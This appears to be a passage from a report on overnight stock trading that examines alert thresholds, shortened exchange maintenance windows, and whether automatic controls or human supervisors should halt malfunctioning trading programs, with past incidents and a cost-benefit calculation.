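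Mondaq's *Overnight Equity Trading* (2026) advises firms to test whether their incident procedures work when the people normally responsible are asleep. It also warns that alert levels suited to the day may be useless at night. Suppose a system raises an alert after a program trades 50,000 shares in an hour. If a stock normally trades 2,000 shares overnight, a faulty program could trade five times that volume without setting off the alert.

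Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, pointed out in The Daily Upside's *SEC Gives a Nod to Nocturnal Traders* that firms will have to monitor markets at times when the SEC may not.

Technical staff will have less time for repairs, because the exchanges' nightly closure will shrink from eight hours to one. An hour may be too short to process complicated changes to a company's shares, such as a stock split. The listing exchanges therefore plan to halt trading in affected shares during that hour and not resume it until 8 a.m., according to Mondaq. Chuck Mack of Nasdaq told Protos that exchanges already design their systems around maintenance, software updates and switching to backups.

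NYSE's failure in January 2023 shows why the shorter closure matters. It began with evening maintenance and kept staff busy until about 3:33 a.m. An exchange with an overnight session would have had to deal with such a fault during trading. A move to trading seven days a week would leave even less time for maintenance. SIFMA reports that participants at its own roundtable wanted venues to coordinate such a move, including how firms supervise trading.

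### Who should stop a program

One position is that machines should stop first and people should decide when to restart. The SEC criticized Knight for having no way to halt its router in response to the router's own abnormal activity, which supports this position. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that other brokers consider this criticism when they review their controls. Linda Giordano of Crisil Coalition Greenwich wants automatic pauses in the overnight session too, though these would stop everyone's trading.

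Alternatively, a person could hold the authority to stop a program throughout, with machines providing alerts. A person can take account of a headline, a client's instructions or trouble at another exchange. RTS 6 requires monitoring staff to act when necessary, but it also requires automatic controls, so it does not fully support either position.

| Case | If machines stop first | If only a person can stop the program |
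|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | A working position limit could have acted within seconds | Staff took about 45 minutes |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | The blocks worked until an employee lifted them | Staff noticed before the open but did not cancel the orders in time |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A limit set too wide suspended few orders | The trader took nearly 14 minutes |
| 24 August 2015 | Limits set for ordinary days could have removed market makers that were working properly | People could have kept them trading, but had only minutes to decide |
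| Nvidia, 12 November 2026 | A limit on the price move could have stopped programs reacting to real news | Supervisors had the night to adjust them |

The first three cases favour automatic stopping, if someone has set the limits well. The last two favour human judgement, although the public record does not show what individual firms did on those days.

The cost of a false alarm also matters. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm indicates a malfunction, *L* the loss that an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a program that was working correctly. Automatic stopping is worthwhile on average if:

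*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which means that *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*).

At Knight's rate, a firm loses about $51 million by waiting five minutes for a person. If a false stop costs $500,000 in lost profit and hedging, the machine should stop trading without waiting, even if only 1 alarm in 100 is real. For a small program that would lose only $100,000 in those five minutes, about 83 alarms in 100 would have to be real to justify an automatic stop.

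This calculation leaves out the harm to other firms. After overnight news, hundreds of firms may receive false alarms at the same moment, and if all their programs stop, the fall in prices gets worse for everyone. *C* is then higher for the market than for any one firm, and a firm has little reason to count the extra cost.

Whether a machine or a person should stop a trading program can depend on what triggered the alarm. Some signs of a malfunction have little to do with news, such as a program buying more shares than its client ordered or using a price that has stopped updating. A machine can safely stop the program in these cases, because no news could justify the orders. A large price move or a sudden trading loss could come from either a malfunction or the news. The machine could then block trades that increase the firm's risk, allow trades that reduce it, and alert a person to decide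 the rest. The firm would still need a loss limit in case nobody answered.

In either arrangement, a person should be able to stop a program at any time, and restarting it should be harder than stopping it. A firm could require staff to identify the cause of a block and get a second person's approval before lifting it. After real news, the cause might be that the message limit is too low for a busy morning. At Goldman, the same rule would have made someone ask why the system was sending thousands of options orders at $1.
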